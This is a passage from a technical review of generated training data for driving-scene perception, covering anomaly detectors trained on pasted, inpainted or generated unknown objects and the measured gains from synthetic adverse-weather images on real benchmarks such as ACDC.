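For rare classes, the choice of sample matters more than its size. Suppose motorcycles appear in 2 percent of the images and one in ten has a wrong label. A random sample of 200 images contains about four motorcycles, so it has only a one-in-three chance of including a mislabelled one. An auditor who looks at 30 motorcycles has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one error. Regions where the original map and the new labels disagree are also worth checking. Some disagreements only reflect different class definitions, as with pickup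 trucks, but others are mistakes by the generator or the labeller.

An audit of this kind can find missing objects and confused classes, but it is much less useful for finding boundaries that are two pixels off. It is weakest at night. When a scene was too dark to read, ACDC's annotators could consult a daylight photograph of the same place, but no such photograph exists for a generated street.

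## Training detectors on generated unknown objects

Relabelling and filtering assume that every object in an image has a correct class. A network trained to predict only the 19 Cityscapes classes has no correct class for a cow on the road, but it still gives one of them the highest probability.

It can win with high confidence, because the softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. Suppose a network with three classes gives a car the scores 8, 1 and 1. The class "car" then gets a probability of 0.998. If a cow gets 4, −3 and −3, "car" again gets 0.998, although every class fits the cow worse than it fitted the car. Many detectors therefore use the scores themselves. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios*, start from the energy,

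$$E = \log \sum_i e^{s_i},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of class $i$. It is 8.0 for the car and 4.0 for the cow, so a low energy makes a pixel suspicious. But the energy can also be low for a known object that is hard to recognise, and ordinary training does nothing to keep it low for unknown ones. Detectors improve a great deal when they see examples of unknown objects in training.

### Outlier exposure and observer networks

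In outlier exposure, engineers put objects from outside the class list into ordinary training images, mark their pixels as unknown, and train the network to score them differently from the rest. Apart from an entropy term, the loss that Xia and colleagues use for a pixel is

$$-\log \sigma(-E)\ \text{ if it is unknown,}\qquad -\log\bigl(1-\sigma(-E)\bigr)\ \text{ if it is known,}$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. An unknown pixel with an energy of 4 has a loss of 4.0, and one with an energy of −4 has a loss of only 0.02, so training pushes the energy of unknown pixels down. The examples don't have to include cows. They are stand-ins, and the hope is that a detector trained on sofas and giraffes will react to anything that resembles none of the known classes.

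ObsNet is an observer network that learns to predict which pixels a segmentation network has mislabeled, without changing that network. It needs mistakes to learn from, but a well-trained segmentation network makes few on its own training images. Local adversarial attacks provide more by making small, calculated changes to one region of an image so that the segmentation network mislabels it. Because the segmentation network also mislabels every unknown object, a good observer should flag those objects too.

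*Anomalies-by-Synthesis* (Ancha et al., 2025) runs a diffusion model on each camera image to find unknown objects, whereas outlier exposure and ObsNet need a generator only during training, if at all.

### Familiar texture in an unfamiliar shape

Robusta cannot generate a cow because its training labels have no cow class, but it can fill a cow's outline with the texture of a class it was trained on. To train detectors, Hariat and colleagues took the outlines of animals and rocks from MUAD, a simulated driving dataset, and had Robusta fill them with the texture of cars.

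They trained two detectors on the resulting images. ObsNet used the generated objects as its source of mistakes, and a plain binary network classified each pixel as known or unknown. The table gives AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 in percent. Softmax confidence and Deep Ensembles use no stand-in objects.

| Detector | StreetHazards (simulated) | BDD-Anomaly (real) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 86.60 / 6.91 / 35.74 | 85.15 / 4.50 / 28.78 |
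| Deep Ensembles | 87.94 / 8.32 / 30.29 | 84.80 / 5.24 / 28.55 |
| ObsNet, adversarial attacks | 95.37 / 10.91 / 15.78 | 88.16 / 1.71 / 21.71 |
| Binary network, Robusta images | 95.91 / 13.58 / 13.05 | 92.99 / 2.45 / 20.06 |
| ObsNet, Robusta images | 96.27 / 15.60 / 14.81 | 96.86 / 5.53 / 14.51 |

The most informative comparison is between the two ObsNet rows with different training images. Generated objects raised the AUPR on StreetHazards from 10.91 to 15.60 and the AUROC on BDD-Anomaly from 88.16 to 96.86. BDD-Anomaly contains real photographs, but the AUPR there was only 5.53, so about 1 in 18 flagged pixels belongs to an unknown object, averaged over all recall levels. Deep Ensembles had nearly the same AUPR, 5.24, although its AUROC was 12 points lower.

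Results on real road hazards are mixed. Hariat and colleagues evidently tested on RoadAnomaly21, the 100-image anomaly track of the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark, rather than the older 60-image RoadAnomaly set, since their softmax baseline has the same scores as the one in the benchmark's official results. The binary network trained on Robusta's images reached an object-level F1 of 48.2, compared with 45.1 for ObsNet trained with adversarial attacks. However, its pixel-level AUPR was lower, at 70.3 compared with 75.4. When set to catch 95 percent of unknown pixels, it also wrongly flagged 45.3 percent of ordinary pixels (its FPR95), compared with 26.7 percent for ObsNet.

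The object-level score can improve even when FPR95 worsens, because it measures how well the flagged regions match whole objects at a single threshold, while FPR95 depends on the unknown pixels that are hardest to find. The comparison also changes both the detector and the data. Hariat and colleagues report no result for ObsNet with Robusta's images on this set, so it is unclear whether the generated images or the simpler detector caused the extra false alarms.

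### Inpainting an object from a prompt

Diffusion models can generate stand-in objects, such as a cow, with their own texture and shape. Loiseau and colleagues insert such objects into Cityscapes photographs by inpainting, in which a model redraws one region of a picture and leaves the rest unchanged. They choose a random square whose side is between a quarter and half of the image's height, or 256 to 512 pixels. They then crop a region around it that is 1.5 times as wide and high, to include some of the surroundings, and resize the crop to 512 × 512 pixels. Stable Diffusion fills the inner square with noise and denoises it using a prompt such as "A photo of an armchair", at a guidance scale of 15.

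Grounded Segment Anything, a model that outlines whatever a text prompt names, then finds the armchair's mask. The crop goes back into the photograph at its original size, and a weaker round of noising and denoising hides the seam. (The same images can also serve as a test set.)

The enlarged crop matters because diffusion models draw small objects badly. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025) also enlarges the crop. It reports that Flux and Qwen Image produce more realistic pictures than Stable Diffusion, but are worse at drawing objects that do not belong in the scene and control the redrawn region less precisely. These newer generators can therefore be less suitable for creating unknown objects, despite their realism.

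The 42 prompts range from zebras to toilets and arcade machines. They also include "baby", which Cityscapes would label as a person, and "billboard" and "graffiti", which are ordinary parts of a street, so a detector trained on them learns to raise some false alarms.

Loiseau and colleagues used the images to train RbA ("rejected by all"), which scores a pixel as unknown when it fits none of the known classes. They compared these images with a much simpler source of outliers, objects cut out of COCO and pasted into Cityscapes. COCO is a large collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined the objects. The test images were real. Swin-B is the smaller backbone and Swin-L the larger, and each cell gives AUPR and FPR95 in percent.

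| Outliers in training | Swin-B | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 / 11.8 | 79.6 / 15.0 |
| Pasted COCO objects | 85.3 / 8.5 | 88.7 / 8.2 |
| Inpainted, hand-selected | 84.9 / 8.1 | 88.0 / 7.9 |
| Inpainted, all | 84.8 / 8.2 | 88.6 / 8.3 |

Any of the three sources improves the detector considerably. The differences between them are tiny and probably within the noise, especially as the test set may have been very small. Loiseau and colleagues name RoadAnomaly21 as the test set, but their scores for Swin-B without outliers are identical to those that *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2024) reports for RbA on the older set of 60 images.

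Selecting images by hand for realism did not help either. Loiseau and colleagues suspect that training for this task does not require much realism, which would also explain why crude pasting works. But the hand-selected set had only 656 images, compared with 23,040 in the full set, so more realistic images may have made up for the smaller number. Training on 656 randomly chosen images would have distinguished between the two explanations.

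### Is generation better than cutting and pasting?

If pasted photographs work as well as generated objects, there is little reason to run a diffusion model. Hariat and colleagues reply that pasting needs a library of finely outlined objects, which is expensive to annotate, while a generator can work from a bare shape or a prompt. This argument is weaker for objects that COCO already outlines than for hazards it lacks, such as a cement mixer or a pile of dumped clothes. Generation also depends indirectly on annotation, since Robusta's shapes come from a labelled simulated dataset and the masks of inpainted objects come from a segmentation model trained on several large datasets.

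De Jorge and colleagues ran the fairest comparison, because they inpainted the same object classes that other researchers paste from COCO. Their pipeline, POC (Placing Objects in Context), differs from Loiseau's in two main ways. First, it finds the road and places the object there, so that objects do not appear in midair. Human judges preferred these placements to random ones in 43 percent of image pairs, preferred the random ones in 18 percent, and had no clear preference in the rest. Second, POC keeps the inpainted pixels only inside a softened mask of the object, because the inpainting model otherwise alters surrounding details such as lane markings.

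The table gives the AUPR of three detectors, first with pasted and then with inpainted objects. RPL adds a small trainable module to a frozen segmentation network. Mask2Anomaly and RbA build on Mask2Former, which classifies whole regions instead of single pixels. All three test sets are real. Fishyscapes Lost & Found shows objects that people placed on German streets.

| Detector | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles |
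|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | 64.5 → 73.0 | 94.7 → 92.1 | 94.8 → 96.0 |
| RPL | 58.4 → 69.2 | 78.3 → 68.0 | 94.3 → 92.3 |
| RbA | 70.9 → 78.9 | 91.1 → 89.4 | 98.2 → 98.4 |

Inpainting improved all three detectors by 8 to 11 points on Lost & Found but made all three worse on the anomaly track. RPL had the largest decline there, with FPR95 rising from 18.1 to 46.8 percent. The most likely reason is that Lost & Found looks more like Cityscapes. It uses a similar camera set-up, whereas the anomaly track uses photographs from the web. De Jorge and colleagues found that unknown objects get high anomaly scores on every dataset, but that ordinary pixels also get higher scores when the scenes look unlike the training images. Training on objects that blend smoothly into Cityscapes streets may make a detector sensitive to smaller differences from Cityscapes, and so raise its scores across the whole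 of a web photograph.

The choice of objects can matter as much as the method of inserting them into the image. When de Jorge and colleagues inpainted 25 kinds of object likely to appear on a street, instead of the COCO classes, RPL scored 78.2 on the anomaly track, almost the same as with pasting.

These differences are small compared with the effect of training without outliers, which left RPL with an AUPR of 1.6 on Lost & Found. Outlier exposure did almost no harm to ordinary segmentation, whichever objects de Jorge and colleagues used, and changed the Cityscapes mIoU of each of the three networks by at most 0.2 points.

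### Larger generated sets and official scores

Xia and colleagues train on 25,051 generated objects and 19,449 from COCO in DiffEEL, a method that also includes their energy-based loss. Stable Diffusion generates each object in a separate image, such as a dog in the wild, and a second model cuts it out. A blending model then selects a position for the object in a Cityscapes photograph and adjusts its size and lighting.

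In an ablation with RPL, they compared this mixture with the same number of COCO objects. AUPR rose from 66.7 to 71.0 on Lost & Found and from 59.4 to 63.9 on ComsAmy, their own collection of 468 web photographs, but did not change on the older RoadAnomaly set. The blending model was also new, so the generated objects may account for only part of the gain. With the full method, using half as many objects lowered the score by 1.5 to 4.9 points, depending on the test set, which makes it more plausible that realism compensated for the small size of Loiseau's hand-selected set.

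The organisers of Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan evaluate submissions on hidden test labels, so their scores are the most trustworthy. Those that Xia and colleagues list, as AUPR and FPR95, are:

| Detector | Outliers in training | Lost & Found | Anomalies | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | None | 2.9 / 44.8 | 28.0 / 72.1 | 15.7 / 16.6 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Pasted | 46.0 / 4.4 | 88.7 / 14.6 | 93.3 / 0.2 |
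| RPL | Pasted | 55.4 / 2.3 | 83.5 / 11.7 | 85.9 / 0.6 |
| RPL with DiffEEL | Generated and pasted | 71.4 / 1.3 | 84.1 / 12.8 | 84.5 / 0.8 |

DiffEEL gained 16 points of AUPR on Lost & Found, but part of that gain must come from the new loss. On SegmentMeIfYouCan it made almost no difference, and Mask2Anomaly, trained with plain pasted objects, had the best AUPR on both tracks. The binary network trained on Robusta's images had an AUPR of 70.3, well below all the detectors in the table that were trained on pasted objects.

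Bad weather remains a problem for every detector. DiffEEL raised RPL's AUPR from 65.4 to 72.5 on the clear-weather photographs in ComsAmy, and from 49.7 to 54.7 on those with rain, fog, snow, darkness or sandstorms. In these adverse conditions, it also reduced FPR95 from 61.4 to 47.3 percent, which is still very high.

In *ClimaOoD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) generated whole street scenes from label maps in six conditions, including fog, snow and night. A placement network then selected a spot on the drivable surface and a size that fit the perspective, and Stable Diffusion inpainted one of 93 kinds of object there. They trained four detectors on the 10,230 images and tested each on four real test sets. AUPR improved in 14 of the 16 cases, and the average gain across all 16 was 2.9 points. It fell by about half a point in the other two cases, RbA on the obstacle track and Mask2Anomaly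 on the anomaly track.

Liu and colleagues also trained two detectors on clear city streets alone. This gave a little under half of the full set's AUPR gain on the anomaly track, so the variety of weather and places seems to help. It is less certain how much the full set improves on pasting. They describe their baseline as an equally large mix of pasted and text-to-image data, but RPL's baseline scores on Lost & Found and the older RoadAnomaly set are within 0.01 points of published scores for pasted COCO objects. If the baselines came from earlier papers, the training runs could differ in more than their data.

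The scores on the anomaly track also appear to come from its 10 public validation images instead of the 100 hidden test images. Mask2Anomaly's baseline score there is 95.5, compared with 88.7 in the official results. With so few images, gains of two or three points are weak evidence.

### "Unknown" or only "edited"?

In a training set made by pasting or inpainting, every unknown object has an artificial outline or texture, while everything else comes straight from a camera. A detector could get a perfect training score by flagging edited pixels, and it would then miss a real unknown object, such as a cow. Xia and colleagues raise this concern about pasted objects, whose lighting, size and position often don't match the background. Better blending reduces the visible mismatch, but a network may still detect traces of editing that people cannot see.

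Tests on real photographs show that the detector learned something about objects and does not rely only on editing traces. Training on inpainted COCO classes raised RPL's AUPR on Lost & Found from 1.6 to 69.2, and the obstacles in that dataset were physically on the road, not edited into the images. The detector could still rely partly on editing traces, in which case it would do better on edited objects than on real ones.

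De Jorge and colleagues tested whether detectors flag every generated object, known or unknown. They added six known classes (generated cars, buses, people, riders, bicycles and motorcycles) to an inpainted test set with 25 unknown classes. If all 31 classes covered equal areas, a detector that flagged everything generated would be wrong in about 19 percent of its detections, and its AUPR could not exceed roughly 81 percent. Mask2Anomaly and RPL, trained on inpainted COCO classes, scored 94.7 and 94.3 percent, so they almost certainly distinguish generated known objects, such as cars, from generated unknown ones, such as sheep.

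Detectors trained with pasted objects had never seen an inpainted one, and they scored 93.9 and 88.4 on the same images. Familiarity with the generator can therefore explain very little of Mask2Anomaly's result. It might explain up to six points of RPL's, although the more realistic training objects could also account for those points.

Loiseau and colleagues inpainted cars into Cityscapes images and found that segmentation networks responded to them much as they do to real cars, and quite differently from generated unknown objects. These were ordinary networks that had not trained on generated outliers. The experiment therefore shows that a generated car is recognisable as a car, but not whether a detector would flag such a car as unknown after training on thousands of examples in which every generated object was unknown.

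Robusta largely avoids the problem because it generates the entire image, including the road and the ordinary cars, so the detector can't use signs of generation to pick out the unknown objects. However, its stand-ins for unknown objects all have the texture of a known class in the wrong outline, whereas a real unknown object, such as a cow, has its own texture. A detector that has learned to look for misshapen cars might well do poorly on RoadAnomaly, but Hariat and colleagues did not test this explanation.

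A more direct test would compare a detector's false alarms on generated cars and pedestrians with those on photographed ones. De Jorge and colleagues include the generated ones in a single overall score and report no separate result for them. Researchers could also add generated cars and pedestrians to the training set and label them as known, so that recognising the generator's output would no longer help the detector tell unknown objects from known ones.

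A network's architecture also affects how well it transfers what it learns from generated objects to real ones. De Jorge and colleagues added six animal classes to Cityscapes by inpainting and tested the networks on real photographs of those animals from Pascal, a general image collection. Segmenter, a transformer, reached an mIoU of 92.4, close to the 94.8 it reached when trained on Pascal's own photographs. DeepLabv3+ reached 30.4, compared with 80.6 when trained on Pascal. Artifacts left by the generator are probably not the main cause of that gap, because DeepLabv3+ also transferred badly when trained on ordinary Cityscapes photographs, scoring 42.2 on Pascal's vehicles and people, while Segmenter scored 79.9. An engineer who expects cows on a particular route could therefore use generated images to add a cow class to the network instead of relying on an unknown-object alarm, provided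 that the network transfers as well as Segmenter.

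## Measured gains on real images

Generated images are worth making only if networks trained on them label real photographs better. A test of this has to use photographs of real bad weather instead of images with weather effects overlaid. It should start from a strong network, because almost any extra data improves a weak one. Two comparisons that many papers omit are equally important. Training with simple hand-written augmentation shows whether the generator was necessary, and training on real, labelled bad-weather photographs shows how much improvement was possible.

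Comparing scores across conditions can mislead, so it is safer to look at the gain within each condition. Shapiro and colleagues measured the objects in ACDC and found the highest proportion of small ones in the clear photographs, which helps explain why networks sometimes score higher in fog than in clear weather. Tuning on the validation images is another risk. *Bridging the Generalization Gap in Adverse Weather Segmentation* (2026), an entry to a public challenge, identifies the drop from validation to test scores as the central problem in the field.

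The study by Shapiro and colleagues, who work at Bosch, has real test photographs, a strong network and both comparisons.

### From simulated weather to real photographs

Shapiro and colleagues wanted a GAN that could turn a clear photograph into a foggy, rainy, snowy or dark one without training on real photographs of those conditions. They used the CARLA driving simulator to make training pairs that show the same scene in clear weather and in worse conditions. CARLA simulates random traffic in clear weather and logs the position of every vehicle and pedestrian. It then replays the log in fog, rain or darkness, which gives each pair exact labels.

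CARLA's images look artificial, and it cannot render snow. ALDM, a diffusion model that draws from label maps, therefore makes a second version of each frame, using a prompt such as "super heavy fog". ALDM draws some classes badly, including cyclists, so Shapiro and colleagues blend its image with the simulated one:

$$I_B = w\,I_D + (1-w)\,I_S,$$

where $I_D$ is the diffusion image and $I_S$ the simulated frame. The weight $w$ depends on the class. It is 0.9 for buildings, vegetation and sky, 0.3 for pedestrians and cyclists, and 0.1 for cars and traffic lights. If a pixel has a brightness of 100 in the diffusion image and 200 in the simulated one, the blend gives 110 in the sky but 190 on a car. Vehicles therefore stay almost entirely simulated.

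The next step matches the colours to real photographs. For each colour channel it computes

$$V' = \left(\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}\right)^{0.5}(V_s - \mu_s) + \mu_t,$$

where $V_s$ is the original value, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the source image ($s$) and the target ($t$). Suppose a simulated frame has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20, and a dark target has 20 and 5. A value of 80 then becomes 0.5 × 20 + 20 = 30. The targets are 20 unlabelled ACDC photographs for each condition. The method does therefore use some real bad-weather images, although a car maker could easily collect 20.

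The GAN, DAUNIT, trains on the blended pairs, with real clear photographs replacing a tenth of the simulated clear images. It encodes clear and bad-weather images into a shared representation, which it can decode in either style. After training, it converts ACDC's real clear photographs to the bad-weather style, and each converted image keeps the label map that annotators drew for the original.

### Where the Bosch gain appears

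Shapiro and colleagues then fine-tuned REIN on ACDC's clear photographs, either alone or with additional images. Their simple, hand-written augmentation simulates fog by fading the colours, tinting them blue and adding 2,000 semi-transparent blobs. It simulates night by darkening the image, partly with a correction that turns a brightness of 0.5 into 0.2, and shifting the colours away from blue. The table gives the mIoU on ACDC's validation photographs.

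| Images added to the clear photographs | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.48 | 78.65 | 57.81 | 76.97 | 78.57 | 75.09 |
| Hand-written augmentation | 83.32 | 79.51 | 60.61 | 77.79 | 78.20 | 75.86 |
| Generated set | 83.35 | 78.98 | 60.48 | 77.85 | 81.72 | 76.48 |
| Real bad-weather photographs | 85.53 | 82.35 | 62.12 | 82.54 | 78.82 | 78.27 |
| Generated set minus hand-written augmentation | +0.03 | −0.53 | −0.13 | +0.06 | +3.52 | +0.62 |

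The generated set raised the overall score by 1.39 points and the night score by 2.67. The abstract reports these gains relative to the baseline, as 1.85 and 4.62 percent. Hand-written augmentation filters raised the night score slightly more, by 2.80 points. The generated set's overall lead over them comes almost entirely from clear weather, so a developer who only wanted better results in bad weather would have done as well with the filters.

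Shapiro and colleagues calculate that their generated data close 42 percent of the gap between the baseline and training on real bad-weather photographs, but that figure includes scores on clear photographs. On the four bad-weather scores alone, the average gain is 0.9 points for the generated set, 1.1 for hand-written augmentation and 3.9 for real photographs. By that measure, the generated set closes about 24 percent of the gap and hand-written augmentation 28 percent. Shapiro and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and report that the gains are statistically significant, but at a lenient threshold of p < 0.1.

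The generated set also includes the hand-written images. The rest are simulated frames restyled by ControlNet and images from a version of the GAN trained on plain CARLA pairs, without diffusion. The set excludes images from the full chain of simulator, diffusion model and GAN because that chain had done worse in preliminary detection tests. Those tests also used ACDC's validation photographs, so the choice of components may slightly favour the generated set.

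The reason for the gain in clear weather is unclear. Shapiro and colleagues suggest it comes from the amount of data, since they had about five generated images for every real bad-weather image. Their simulated frames also contain unusually many pedestrians and cyclists, and extra examples of rare classes can raise the average across classes. But those examples should have helped in rain too.

The paper also reports a score of 78.57 on ACDC's bad-weather test images, compared with a published 77.6 for REIN. Published versions of such networks usually train only on Cityscapes, so the additional training on ACDC's clear photographs could explain the difference. The 78.57 score also matches the baseline's score on clear validation photographs to two decimals, and the paper has no table to support it, so it needs independent confirmation.

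### Detection, and whether generated fog helps in fog

The preliminary tests measured the average precision of an EVA-02 detector on real bad-weather photographs. It scored 33.3 when trained with hand-written augmentation and 33.9 with images from the GAN that used no diffusion. Adding diffusion lowered the score to 32.8 with ControlNet and 32.5 with ALDM. Training on real bad-weather photographs gave 39.1, so the best generated images were only 0.6 points better than hand-written augmentation and 5.2 points worse than real photographs. Using matching pairs, the main reason for using a simulator, made no significant difference to detection.

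Shapiro and colleagues also trained detectors on the clear photographs plus one bad-weather condition at a time. Each cell gives the average precision with real images of that condition, then with generated ones.

| Condition of the added images | Tested in fog | Tested in rain | Tested at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 44.6 / 46.5 | 31.9 / 32.1 | 21.8 / 20.3 |
| Rain | 51.1 / 47.2 | 35.9 / 31.9 | 21.5 / 21.8 |
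| Night | 46.2 / 48.4 | 32.4 / 31.3 | 24.5 / 21.3 |

Real rain photographs helped most in rain, and real night photographs helped most at night. None of the three generated sets helped most in the condition it depicted. For example, generated night images helped detection in fog more than generated fog images did. The differences between the generated sets are small, but the pattern suggests that these images worked mainly as general augmentation and that the detector learned little from them about any particular condition.

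### Better weather without a generator

The filters in the Bosch study are crude, and newer hand-written methods look far more realistic. Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026), in *Rain Beyond Streaks*, add rain to photographs using only a depth map and a mask of the ground, both of which pretrained networks can supply. Their method, CascadeRS, works in four steps:

1. It mirrors the scene in the wet road. Row $y$ of the road receives a blurred copy of row $2y_0 - y$, where $y_0$ is the highest row that contains ground. The reflection makes up at most 75 percent of the result.
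2. It adds puddles, using smooth random noise to shape their outlines, and distorts the reflections in them with waves and ripples.
3. It adds fog according to depth, with a thin extra layer near the ground.
4. It draws ten layers of rain streaks, which are long and bright near the camera and short and faint in the distance.

In a survey of 77 people, about 61 percent of the realism ratings for these images were 4 or 5 out of 5. TPSeNCE, a GAN, got about 60 percent, although Tijink and colleagues had first discarded its failed images. TPSeNCE sometimes puts puddles where there is no ground, and its users cannot set how heavy the rain is.

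Images that look realistic to people are not necessarily better training data, but a fair test of generated rain should now include a competing method of this quality. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on BDD100K that compared formula-based weather, GANs and style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another. Style transfer, a learned method, gave the best detection scores on real bad-weather photographs.

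### Large gains at night

Other experiments report much larger gains than the Bosch study. For *Cityscape-Adverse*, Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024) made eight versions of every Cityscapes photograph, showing spring, autumn, snow, rain, fog, bright sun, night and dawn. They used CosXLEdit, a diffusion model that follows editing instructions such as "change the weather to rainy", and kept the original labels.

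The researchers checked the edited validation images by hand and accepted between 93 percent (autumn) and 100 percent (night, dawn and sun) of them. In the rejected images, people had partly dissolved into mist, or a flower garden had replaced the road. The researchers left the roughly 23,800 training images unfiltered, partly to find out whether the method could work without human checks.

Six networks were each trained twice, once on the original photographs and once on the edited ones, and both versions were tested on ACDC. The first two columns give the night mIoU, and the others give the change in each condition.

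| Network | Night, original photographs | Night, edited images | Night | Snow | Rain | Fog | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDRNet | 10.6 | 34.8 | +24.2 | +1.8 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 12.2 | 30.7 | +18.5 | +5.0 | +0.4 | +1.2 | +3.6 |
| SegFormer | 18.5 | 34.6 | +16.1 | +3.5 | −3.1 | +2.2 | +3.7 |
| ICNet | 24.6 | 38.3 | +13.7 | +8.0 | +1.1 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Mask2Former | 31.4 | 42.8 | +11.4 | +6.2 | +0.4 | −0.9 | +2.3 |
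| SETR | 38.1 | 43.9 | +5.8 | +6.1 | −0.3 | +4.8 | +4.8 |

These results are strong evidence that training on generated images can improve performance on real photographs. Every network improved at night and in snow, and the night gains are far too large to be noise. DeepLabv3+ also improved on other real datasets, gaining 19.8 points on Dark Zurich and 30.6 on Night Driving, another small set of night photographs. In rain, the average change was about zero, even though the training data included nearly 3,000 rainy images.

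The night gains shrink steadily as the starting score rises, from 24 points for DDRNet to 6 for SETR. REIN, which started at 57.8 in the Bosch study, gained less than 3. This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different generated images. Kim and colleagues report results that better isolate the effect of the network. For HRDA trained on game frames, adding DGInStyle's images raises the ACDC score from 26.1 to 34.2 with an older ResNet-101 backbone, but by only about 2 points with the stronger MiT-B5.

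Some of the baselines in *Cityscape-Adverse* may also be unusually weak at night. Sakaridis and colleagues measured 25.0 for a DeepLabv3+ trained on Cityscapes, about twice the 12.2 in the table, although they used ACDC's test photographs instead of its validation ones.

Suryanto and colleagues included neither hand-written augmentation nor real bad-weather photographs in their comparison. Simple darkening might have produced much of the improvement at night, as it did for REIN. FrozenDrive's lead over hand-written filters is still the best evidence that a network can learn something about night from generated images that it cannot learn from filtered ones, though the evidence comes from only 12 scenes.

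Whether generated images help or hurt can depend on the generator. Suryanto and colleagues also trained the six networks on images from the ControlNet that Loiseau and colleagues had built to produce test images. When DeepLabv3+ was trained on these images alone, its average score across ACDC's four bad-weather conditions fell from 42.6 to 30.3, and adding the original photographs raised it only to 37.3. Suryanto and colleagues attribute the drop to poor realism, and their examples show distorted cars and road markings, details that a label map does not specify.

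### Do overlaid corruptions predict real conditions?

Testing on overlaid noise, blur, fog and snow is reasonable only if networks that handle overlays well also handle real conditions well.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested this on 204 classifiers trained for ImageNet. They realised that a generally better classifier tends to score higher on every test set, so a high score on unusual images does not by itself show robustness. They therefore fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts a model's accuracy on the unusual images from its accuracy on ordinary ones, and defined effective robustness as

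$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on ordinary images and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ its accuracy on unusual ones. Suppose models with 80 percent accuracy on ordinary images usually get 68 percent on the unusual ones. A model that gets 80 and 71 has an effective robustness of 3 points. One that gets 85 and 72, where 72 is typical for such models, has none, although it scores higher on both.

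Effective robustness to corruptions added to images only weakly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, with a correlation of 0.24. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Some corruptions, such as changes in brightness, were better predictors than others, but training on them did not make models substantially more robust to the new photographs.

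Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, reached a much more favourable conclusion for road scenes. They measured the mIoU of segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, both under 15 kinds of overlaid corruption and on the real photographs in ACDC. The correlation was 0.759, which they consider strong enough to use overlays in place of real photographs when comparing networks. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats this conclusion in a larger benchmark.

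The correlation was much weaker for some of the conditions that matter most:

| Overlaid corruption | Real condition in ACDC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Results on images with overlaid fog do little to predict which network will do best in real fog. The standard brightness corruption makes images lighter, so it was unlikely to be a good substitute for night.

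The two studies probably disagree mainly because Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores. If three networks score 70, 75 and 80 on clear images, and each loses 20 points to overlaid corruption and 25 to real weather, their scores on the overlays and in real weather correlate perfectly. But their clear-image scores would rank them just as well. Taori and colleagues removed the effect of baseline accuracy before calculating their correlation. The kinds of images also differ. Some overlays resemble the snow and fog in ACDC, while ImageNetV2 contains no deliberate change in weather or light. Recalculating the segmentation results with clear-weather accuracy held constant would show which difference matters more.

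Neither study tests whether training on overlays helps in real weather, but the Bosch experiments do. In those, hand-written augmentation improved REIN by 2.8 points at night and by less than a point in rain and snow, with no improvement in fog.

Taori and colleagues' distinction also changes the interpretation of some gains from generated images. In *Cityscape-Adverse*, clear-weather scores rose by about 2.5 points on average and night scores by 15, so the networks clearly became more robust to darkness. Their rain scores did not improve as much as their clear-weather scores. In the Bosch study, the generated set raised the clear score by 3.2 points and the average bad-weather score by 0.9, so REIN became more accurate, but its drop in accuracy from clear to bad weather grew.

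### Pretrained backbones and unlabelled photographs

Training on larger and more varied collections of real images was the only change that improved robustness on several kinds of new photographs in Taori and colleagues' tests, and it did not always help. The best model trained on extra data reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, but another model trained on 300 million images showed no improvement.

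Large pretrained backbones have had more success in road scenes than generated images. Shapiro and colleagues list published ACDC scores of 77.6 for REIN and 77.9 for VLTSeg, which fine-tunes an image encoder pretrained on captioned pictures. Neither method trains its segmentation network on bad-weather road photographs. DGInStyle's images raised the score of HRDA, trained on Cityscapes, by only 1.3 points, to 61.0. The test photographs differ, but replacing the backbone seems to help more than ten times as much as adding generated images.

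However, a backbone this large has to run in the vehicle. Both approaches also draw on huge collections of real images, which makes the comparison less clear-cut. A pretrained backbone learns from these images directly, while a diffusion model uses what it has learned from them to generate new training images.

Unlabelled photographs of the real conditions are another alternative and cost far less than labelled ones. *Ultra* (2026) trains HRDA on labelled Cityscapes images and unlabelled bad-weather photographs from ACDC, and reaches 73.0 on both the validation and test sets, about 12 points more than HRDA with DGInStyle's images. Part of the advantage comes from *Ultra*'s training method, and the unlabelled photographs come from the same recording campaign as the test images. A developer who can drive through fog and snow with a camera should still probably do that before building a generator.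 Generated images are more useful for conditions that nobody can record safely or often enough.

Developers can also combine synthetic images with real labels. Leta and colleagues pretrained the fast network PIDNet on clear images paired with artificially degraded copies, then fine-tuned it on ACDC's labelled photographs. It scored 75.07 on the test set, about the same as the much heavier HRNet. The score also depends on the real labels, so it doesn't measure how much the synthetic pairs contributed.

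None of the training experiments above compares generated weather with real bad-weather photographs retrieved from the web. That comparison would be a demanding test, because Stable Diffusion learned what snow and darkness look like from such photographs. The photographs have no label maps, but a segmentation network could pseudo-label them, as FLEDGE's labeller does for generated images.

### How many images, and in what mixture

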